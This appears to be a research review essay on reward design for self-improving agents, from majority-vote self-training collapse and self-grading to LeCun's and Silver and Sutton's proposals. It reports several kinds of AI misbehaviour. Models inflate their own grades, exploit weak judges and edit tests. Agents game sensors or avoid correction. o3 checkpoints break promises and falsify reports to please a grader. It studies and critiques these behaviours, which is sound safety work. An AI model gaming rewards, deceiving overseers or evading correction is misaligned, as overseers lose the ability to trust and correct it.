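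Each problem's own parameters get only 1/N of the training signal, so with more problems each one takes longer to settle on an answer. The shared parameter gets the signal from all of them. While the problems are undecided, a small accidental shift towards one answer tips some votes, the new votes reward that answer, and the shift grows. If it grows large enough before the problems settle, they all end up with the same answer. The critical number of problems is roughly

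N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F(a)])

where δ is the size of the accidental shift, λ is the strength of the shared parameter and a is the model's initial confidence. F(a) is the speed at which a single problem sharpens, and F* is its highest value. With three votes per problem, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the initial probability of the favoured answer, and F* is about 0.096. Taking λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 for illustration, collapse starts at about 900 problems if p is 62 percent and at about 8,000 if p is 73 percent. Above about 79 percent, small shifts die out however many problems there are.

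Ding tested the mechanism by training a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, without labels. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory could rank runs by their risk of collapse, but its yes-or-no predictions were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. Nobody has yet repeated the removal test in a full-sized language model.

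### Collapse as a measurement

He et al. found that the timing of this collapse can indicate how much a model will gain from ordinary training with an answer key. They train a model on its own majority votes and record the update at which reward accuracy, the share of rewards that agree with the answer key, falls below 1 percent, which they call the Model Collapse Step. In seven models from three families, it ranged from 14 to 195, and the models that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training.

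The test could help a company choose which model to train. According to He and colleagues, measuring all seven models took an estimated 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training each of them on the answer key. They also list as an advantage that the test needs no correct answers. That is true of the training, but by their definition someone needs the answers to tell when reward accuracy has dropped below 1 percent. Seven models is also a small sample for a claim about models in general.

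### Wrong pseudo-labels and the price of correcting them

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (May 2026) gives the clearest evidence of what causes the collapse. Wang, Lu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics in three ways: with correct answers, with majority votes, and with majority votes after removing every problem whose vote was wrong. With ordinary voting, performance rose as usual and then fell rapidly, but removing the wrong votes kept training stable. In the runs that collapsed, mistakes in one round of labels made the next round worse, so the votes had been getting less accurate for some time before test scores dropped sharply.

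This is consistent with the finding that 32 wrong pseudo-labels can be harmless, because those 32 problems were a small, closed set and errors have more opportunity to spread in a large one.

Removing the wrong votes shows why training fails, but it isn't a practical fix because it requires the correct answers. Wang and colleagues instead obtain correct answers for 20 percent of the problems. Two small classifiers choose the problems, using signals such as the spread of answers and their length. A correct answer is most useful when it would change the training signal most. In the example vote, the distance between the eight GRPO scores from the vote and those from the answer key is 4.8. If none of the eight attempts had been correct, the answer key would have given every attempt a score of zero, and the distance would be 2.8. The best problems to choose are therefore those that the model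 sometimes solves but usually gets wrong. With these answers, training consistently beat TTRL and came much closer to the results of training with a full answer key.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that collecting more votes is no substitute for obtaining known correct answers. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right 40 percent of the time. A majority vote is wrong 65 percent of the time with three attempts, 73 percent with nine, and about 95 percent with 65. More attempts give a steadier estimate of the model's usual answer, but that answer is wrong. The votes alone can't reveal the problem, because agreement on a wrong answer looks the same as agreement on a right one.

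Wang and colleagues therefore address only the other source of error, a vote that would come out differently if the model tried again. Their method makes more cautious updates when the votes are split, and it matched or beat the best rival in 24 of 30 comparisons. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) similarly rewards only answers with strong agreement, and it uses negative labels to rule out others. Neither method can correct the model when its votes strongly agree on a wrong answer.

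### Rewards anchored outside the model

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (He et al., 2026) notes that purely internal rewards are not tied to a target answer, an outcome in the environment or a human judgement. It recommends tying them to an external check without going back to human labels. A program can run code against tests, a proof checker can verify a proof, and a numerical calculation can check an integral. These solutions are hard to find but take little compute to check, and the checks stay equally reliable as the model improves. Unlabelled text can also provide a check, because the model's predictions can be compared with the next words in a document.

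Their own experiment is a weaker example of this idea. It uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model proposes a solution, then judges in response to a second prompt whether the solution is correct, and that judgment is the reward. Models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters learned much more this way than from a confidence reward. The judgments became less accurate after about 200 updates, when the model seemed to be exploiting its own checks, but their accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising.

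He and colleagues present this as an external reward, but the same model solves the puzzle and judges the solution. The reward is reliable because the arithmetic is easy to check. An untuned version of the smaller model learned with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions learned with both. The reward therefore depended partly on how the designer worded the prompt.

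### A model that writes its own grade

A designer can also let the model set the reward directly. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that inflating the grade is the best policy under three conditions, when rewards lie between 0 and 1:

- Some manipulating action always brings the maximum reward of 1, whatever the true state of the task.
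- Working on the task brings an average reward of at most r_task per step, which is less than 1.
- The agent can take the manipulating action in every state.

The proof compares two plans. An agent that manipulates at every step earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the most that anyone can earn. An agent that works on the task for one step earns at most r_task for that step and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. The difference is at least

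1/(1 − γ) − r_task − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r_task

which is positive. If honest work earns 0.8 and γ is 0.9, manipulation is worth 10 and one honest step followed by manipulation is worth at most 9.8. Metoyer's reset button did not meet these conditions, because its total payoff was limited and solving the task was worth more.

When a model writes both an answer and its grade, the manipulating action is to write a grade of 1. The proof therefore predicts inflated grades, but not bad answers. A good answer graded 1 earns the same reward as nonsense graded 1, so the reward no longer gives the model any reason to answer well.

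Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They compared three conditions. In Control, the model only answered, and an external score was the reward. In Honest, the model also graded itself, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In Selfgrade, the grade was the reward. Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so only the link between grade and reward differed.

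The effect was largest in summarisation. In Selfgrade, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In Control, both were about 0.20. The gap between grade and accuracy reached about 0.92 in Selfgrade, compared with about 0.55 in Honest, where the grade did not affect the reward. Removing the incentive to inflate grades therefore reduced the gap by only about two-fifths.

Part of the 0.55 may come from how summaries were scored. The external score was ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary. Even good summaries usually score far below 1, so a model that gave a decent summary 0.7 would look overconfident. But this can't explain why accuracy fell from 0.20 in Control to 0.05 in Selfgrade.

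Inflation in Selfgrade was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. In Honest, it was close to zero or negative for film reviews and for arithmetic, where answers are clearly right or wrong. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but kept an accuracy of 0.75. This is consistent with the proof, which does not rule out good answers.

The experiment covers only two models, three tasks and 500 rounds of training on 100 examples, and the paper does not report variation between runs. The manipulation it studies, writing a high number, is also about the simplest possible. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when those grades do not affect its reward, for example if it recognises that people will use them to decide whether to deploy it.

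### Mistakes that convince the judge

Newer experiments have a model judge whether an answer is correct instead of letting it choose a grade. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics this way. The model answered each of 128 questions four times, judged its own answers, and then learned to prefer those it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 94 percent of its answers, up from 72 percent, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20 percent. A control model trained on correct answers showed no such inflation.

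Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by preventing the models from reasoning at length. A judge can overstate accuracy by no more than the share of answers that are wrong, so the overstatement can be larger when the model is weak. When the models could reason freely, they started with 76 to 88 percent of answers correct, and the overstatement was only 9 to 13 percentage points.

Even when judges from three model families all had to agree, they accepted 65 percent of the wrong answers on average. Having the judge write down its own answer before assessing the other one cut the acceptance of wrong answers to 1 percent, from 72 percent with a prompt that merely told the judge to recompute the answer. A related reward, given only when an answer matched the judge's independent solution, went to no wrong answers in three training runs. This prevented inflation, but the model's accuracy in mathematics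 stayed about the same.

Having the judge write its own solution first helps only if it can solve the problem, and the 4-billion-parameter judge could solve 93 percent of these problems. In a programming test, the method made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse. Comparing an answer with one independent attempt is also much like a vote with a single voter, so it would reinforce a mistake that the model makes consistently. Two rounds of training are too few to show whether the method would avoid the later collapse that He and colleagues found.

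A separate judge can fail in the same way. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models against frozen judges that could not see the correct answers. The table shows results for a 500-million-parameter model after 150 updates, tested on questions it had not trained on.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
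| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Within a model family, the larger judge was harder to fool, but none of the judges made the model noticeably more accurate. The same model ended at 32 percent accuracy when an answer key provided the reward, so the judges did not cause the lack of improvement, but they did cause the steep falls in accuracy. A model three times larger gained about five points with the answer key but had no detectable gain with any judge. One wrong solution that the strongest judge accepted was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

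The exploits can look stranger outside mathematics. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) found that models trained directly on their own verdicts inserted stray non-English tokens into the stories they wrote. All the models trained in these self-grading and judging experiments had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the results don't show how much a larger model would inflate its scores.

A model can also reinforce its own mistakes without any change to its weights. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save each finished task with a score and look up similar tasks later. If the agent gives a wrong solution a high score, it later treats that solution as a trusted example. Having a stronger model regrade the memories was not enough, because it tended to misgrade the same ones. Asadolahi and colleagues prove that a second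 score can correct the first only if it tracks the truth and its errors are not tied to the first score's errors. On a test of writing database queries, an agent without memory got 52.4 percent right and one with self-graded memories got 54.0 percent. Lowering suspicious scores, without using an answer key, raised the second figure to 56.9 percent.

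## Proposals for general agents: which part of the reward is fixed and which is learned

A language model that grades its own answers can raise its grade without answering any better. To prevent this, a designer can fix the reward so that training cannot change it, or have people correct it when the agent goes wrong. Yann LeCun's proposal for general-purpose agents takes the first approach and hard-wires the agent's basic drives. David Silver and Richard Sutton's proposal takes the second, with a neural network that computes the reward and users who can adjust it. Neither proposal includes an experiment, so each has to be judged by its reasoning and by how similar designs have behaved.

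### LeCun's hard-wired drives

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that tries to keep its discomfort low. A cost module computes the discomfort in two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

Here s is the state. The intrinsic cost, IC, is a fixed formula for how bad the current state is, so it is an internal reward with the sign reversed. The trainable critic, TC, is a neural network that predicts future intrinsic cost.

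The intrinsic cost is a sum of separate drives, u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …, where each u is a weight. For a robot, LeCun suggests drives to avoid dangerous heat, overloads and a low battery, a drive to stand up and walk, and curiosity. He also suggests social drives, such as enjoying people's company and praise, and finding their pain unpleasant.

The agent uses these costs to plan:

1. A perception module estimates the current state from the sensors.
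2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. The cost module scores each predicted state, and the actor revises the sequence to lower the total.
5. The agent carries out the first action or two and then plans again.

Because the cost function is inside the agent, the agent can score states it has predicted but not reached. In LeCun's example, a self-driving car may need thousands of reinforcement learning trials to learn that taking a bend too fast makes it skid. A car with a good world model could predict the skid and slow down.

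The critic learns from a memory of past states and their intrinsic costs. It takes an old state, predicts a later cost and adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the recorded cost. If a robot's battery ran out an hour after it passed a charger, the critic can learn to predict a high cost when the robot passes a charger with a low battery.

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". If training could change how this cost is computed, the easiest way to reduce it would be to make it zero in every state. The critic can stay trainable because the actual costs correct its predictions.

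### How a fixed drive can still fail

In LeCun's design, a module called the configurator sets the weights on the drives for each task, so a drive can lose its effect even if its formula never changes. If the configurator set the weight on human pain to zero, the agent would ignore human pain. Because of this danger, LeCun prefers to give the configurator flexible control over the critic only. But the critic can also contain subgoals and costs inferred from watching experts, so it partly determines the agent's goals. LeCun leaves open how the configurator would learn to choose subgoals.

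The intrinsic cost also depends on the perception module, which is a trained network. If further training changes how that network represents a person in pain, the same formula will measure something else. The designer would have to freeze part of the perception module too, or check the drives after every round of training.

LeCun's equations can also count the same cost several times, much as GrHDP does with rewards. The planner adds up C over all the predicted states, and each C includes the critic's forecast of later costs. If the critic forecasts the undiscounted sum of those costs, a cost at step 4 counts four times, once when it happens and once in each forecast at steps 1, 2 and 3. The agent would then prefer a cost of 3 at step 1, which adds 3 to the total, to a cost of 1 at step 4, which adds 4. This example is not LeCun's. A planner could avoid the problem by using the critic only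 for the last state of each plan.

Steven Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that a more basic problem is how to write the drives, and that some of LeCun's suggestions would work against human control. For example, an agent that dislikes having a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it.

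The social drives are harder to write, because there is no simple formula for recognising joy or pain. Byrnes imagines people rating frames of the robot's video by whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. A network learns to predict the ratings, and the designer freezes it and adds it to the intrinsic cost. The robot could then score very well by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin, because they would look happy and thank it. It could also make videos with odd textures that the frozen network wrongly classifies as joy.

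The heroin example is speculative, but the language model that Zhao and colleagues trained against a frozen copy of itself learned to exploit that copy's scoring mistakes. A frozen scorer keeps making the same mistakes while the agent gets better at finding them. LeCun's critic may also misjudge plans unlike anything in its memory.

### Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their actions instead of from human data. They object to rewards based on an expert's judgment of an action before its result is known. An expert reading an unusual cake recipe may underrate it, but someone who eats the cake can report whether it tastes good. Silver and Sutton call a signal like the eater's report a grounded reward. Other examples are exam results, heart rate, profit and carbon dioxide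 levels.

No single measurement suits every task, so "Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might use exam results.

Learning then happens at two levels. At the lower level, the agent learns to maximise the network's reward, which it can compute as often as needed. At the upper level, users occasionally report how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the network so that maximising its reward makes users more satisfied. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback can guide a large amount of independent learning.

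The structure is close to the reward search of Singh and colleagues and the learned rewards of Zheng and colleagues, but with user satisfaction in place of a fitness function or game score. Silver and Sutton make this connection in a footnote, where they describe human feedback as the overall objective and the network's output as an intrinsic reward that serves it. The external signal has therefore moved to the upper level, where it arrives less often.

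### A fitness coach and a paint shaker

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes argues that this plan would not produce an agent that wants what its users want. In one of his examples, a fitness agent attaches the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. The figures below are invented to show how the two levels would respond.

| Plan | Recorded steps | Recorded sleep | Reward at 1 point per hour of sleep | Reward at 3 points per hour of sleep |
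|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long run before dawn | 12,000 | 6 hours | 18 | 30 |
| Walk after lunch | 8,000 | 8 hours | 16 | 32 |
| No exercise | 0 | 8 hours | 8 | 24 |
| Tracker on a paint shaker | 60,000 | 8 hours | 68 | 84 |

Each thousand steps earns 1 point throughout. If the agent has only the three honest plans, it first recommends the run. The user is tired and reports low satisfaction, so the network triples the reward for sleep and the agent switches to the walk. This is the kind of correction Silver and Sutton have in mind.

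Once the agent can use the shaker, no choice of weights makes the walk the best plan. If the weight on steps is positive, the shaker scores highest. If it is zero, the walk, the shaker and not exercising all tie, and if it is negative, not exercising beats the walk. A more flexible network could reward exactly 8,000 steps, but the agent could earn the same reward by stopping the shaker at 8,000.

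Byrnes makes the same point about a network with a hundred signals, whose possible combinations he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every combination leads to dangerous behaviour, a clever method for choosing among them does not help.

Byrnes's conclusion holds only if every combination is dangerous, and the shaker example does not show that. The network could also read the user's heart rate, which the shaker would not raise, or the user could complain that the tracker has disappeared. Each extra signal makes cheating harder. Byrnes replies that a more capable agent could force the user to exercise, or threaten the person who administers the Spanish exam. If the reward is satisfaction itself, the agent could pressure the user into reporting it. The argument therefore depends on how capable the agent is and whether people can still correct it.

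### Whether corrections arrive in time

Byrnes accepts that programmers can correct today's agents: they train an agent, watch what it does, and if they dislike the result, switch it off and change the reward. He expects this to fail once an agent can plan well enough to treat the programmers' intervention as an obstacle. Such an agent might behave well until the programmers could no longer stop it.

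In Everitt and colleagues' rocks-and-diamonds world, one agent showed a small version of this problem by avoiding the user. It needed only to foresee the correction, not to be hostile towards the user. Their alternative agent plans as if its present reward would always guide it, so it has no reason to avoid the user. Silver and Sutton do not say which way their agent would plan, although their safety case depends on it.

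That safety case has three parts. An agent that keeps learning can notice that it is causing distress and change its behaviour. People can correct a bad reward gradually, for example before an agent told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources. And real-world experience takes time, which may slow AI self-improvement. Even a drug designed with AI, for example, still needs trials. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

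The argument from slow experience is weakest for work done entirely on computers. Silver and Sutton's example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, which started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more without any delay from events in the physical world.

A designer could limit the agent to short-term rewards, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. Byrnes agrees that this might remove the incentive to seize control, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that he does not claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe needs an enormous amount of research. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton suggests that people fear future AIs because they see them as "the other". Byrnes answers that researchers can predict an agent's behaviour from its algorithm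 before anyone builds it, as Silver and Sutton do in the rest of their paper.

Byrnes goes further and says it is all but certain that such an agent would only pretend to be kind. He argues that most people have innate social drives and today's language models learn human behaviour from text, while an agent trained only by reward would have neither source of kindness. This shows that kindness needs a source, but "all but certain" is too strong for a design nobody has specified in detail. User feedback would give the agent some reason to treat people well, at least where they can see and report what it does. Byrnes thinks a suitable reward function probably exists and is trying to find one.

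Byrnes's distinction between the two kinds of agent has become more relevant since he wrote. According to Fortune (2026), Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by the investor Sequoia Capital, describes the company's approach as reinforcement learning with no pre-training and no human data. If Byrnes is right about where language models get their decent behavior, the company will need to supply it through the reward or the environment.

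### The reward given and the goal learned

The shaker example is about whether the reward expresses the designer's objective, and it assumes that the agent pursues that reward. But an agent can also learn a different goal from the one its reward describes, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, an agent earned reward for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. Running right led to the coin during training, so the agent's behaviour looked correct until the coin was no longer in that direction.

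Byrnes gives the example of someone who has never taken an addictive drug and may avoid it because they expect to become addicted, even though the drug would strongly activate the brain's reward system. In an artificial agent, the critic's prediction can likewise override the reward when the agent chooses a plan. Training normally corrects the critic after the agent has tried the plan, but that is too late if the plan was for the agent to copy itself to another computer.

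A perfect reward would therefore not guarantee a good agent. A fitness agent might earn its reward during training without gaming it, and learn to pursue high step counts, healthy users or approval. These goals would produce the same behaviour as long as users got fitter by walking and approved of the result. To find out which goal the agent had learned, someone would have to test it in a situation where the goals required different behaviour.

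### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts in language models. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and lets its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. An agent that runs to the right out of habit is not reward-seeking by this definition, even if it always earns the maximum reward.

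Telling a model in its prompt what the grader wants would be a poor test, because models can recognise such a test. One model chose the user's preference on the grounds that graders would reward that choice. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore instilled beliefs about what the grader and another party wanted by training the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. These described what each party wanted but never showed an AI acting on it.

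They trained two copies of each model with opposite beliefs. In one copy, the grader preferred one Python style, such as single quotation marks, and users preferred the alternative. In the other copy, the preferences were swapped. The measure is the difference in behaviour:

gap = R(grader wants f, users want the alternative) − R(grader wants the alternative, users want f)

Here R is the share of answers with feature f. If a model uses single quotation marks 80 percent of the time when the grader prefers them and 30 percent when users do, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Without the conflict, a model might adopt the grader's style because it assumed users wanted it too, as happened in early trials.

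To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target for the grader and leadership versions in all four sets of coding tasks. The version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four, though it favoured users more than the original model did. The researchers attribute the lean towards the grader to weak training.

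### Broken promises in OpenAI's o3

They then tested four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The results changed comparatively little across checkpoints when the conflict did not involve the grader, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to any preference they read about.

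Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
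| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing did not make it less honest. Believing that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior more. The model then usually kept its promise, even though it had read that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, so its honesty also depended on the grader. The pattern was the same in a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

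Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding problems where they learned to edit the tests that checked their work. In short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader's choice of loop style was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15. The invented documents did not mention editing tests, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than how to edit them.

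The o3 result comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the released model also had safety training. The documents may have changed the models in unintended ways, although Højmark and colleagues found no other explanation that fit the trend. The reward came from outside the model throughout, so the experiment does not test LeCun's design or Silver and Sutton's. But it shows that a model can learn to follow its scorer instead of the people the scorer is supposed to represent, and that this tendency can grow during ordinary training.

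This matters for Silver and Sutton because their safety case relies on correcting the reward. Højmark and colleagues suspect that correcting a reward-seeking model may only teach it what the grader rewards in that setting. Suppose the fitness user complains about the paint shaker and the network stops rewarding its use. An agent that wanted the user to be healthy and an agent that wanted reward would both stop using the shaker, but the second would still have a reason to look for a trick the user had not noticed.
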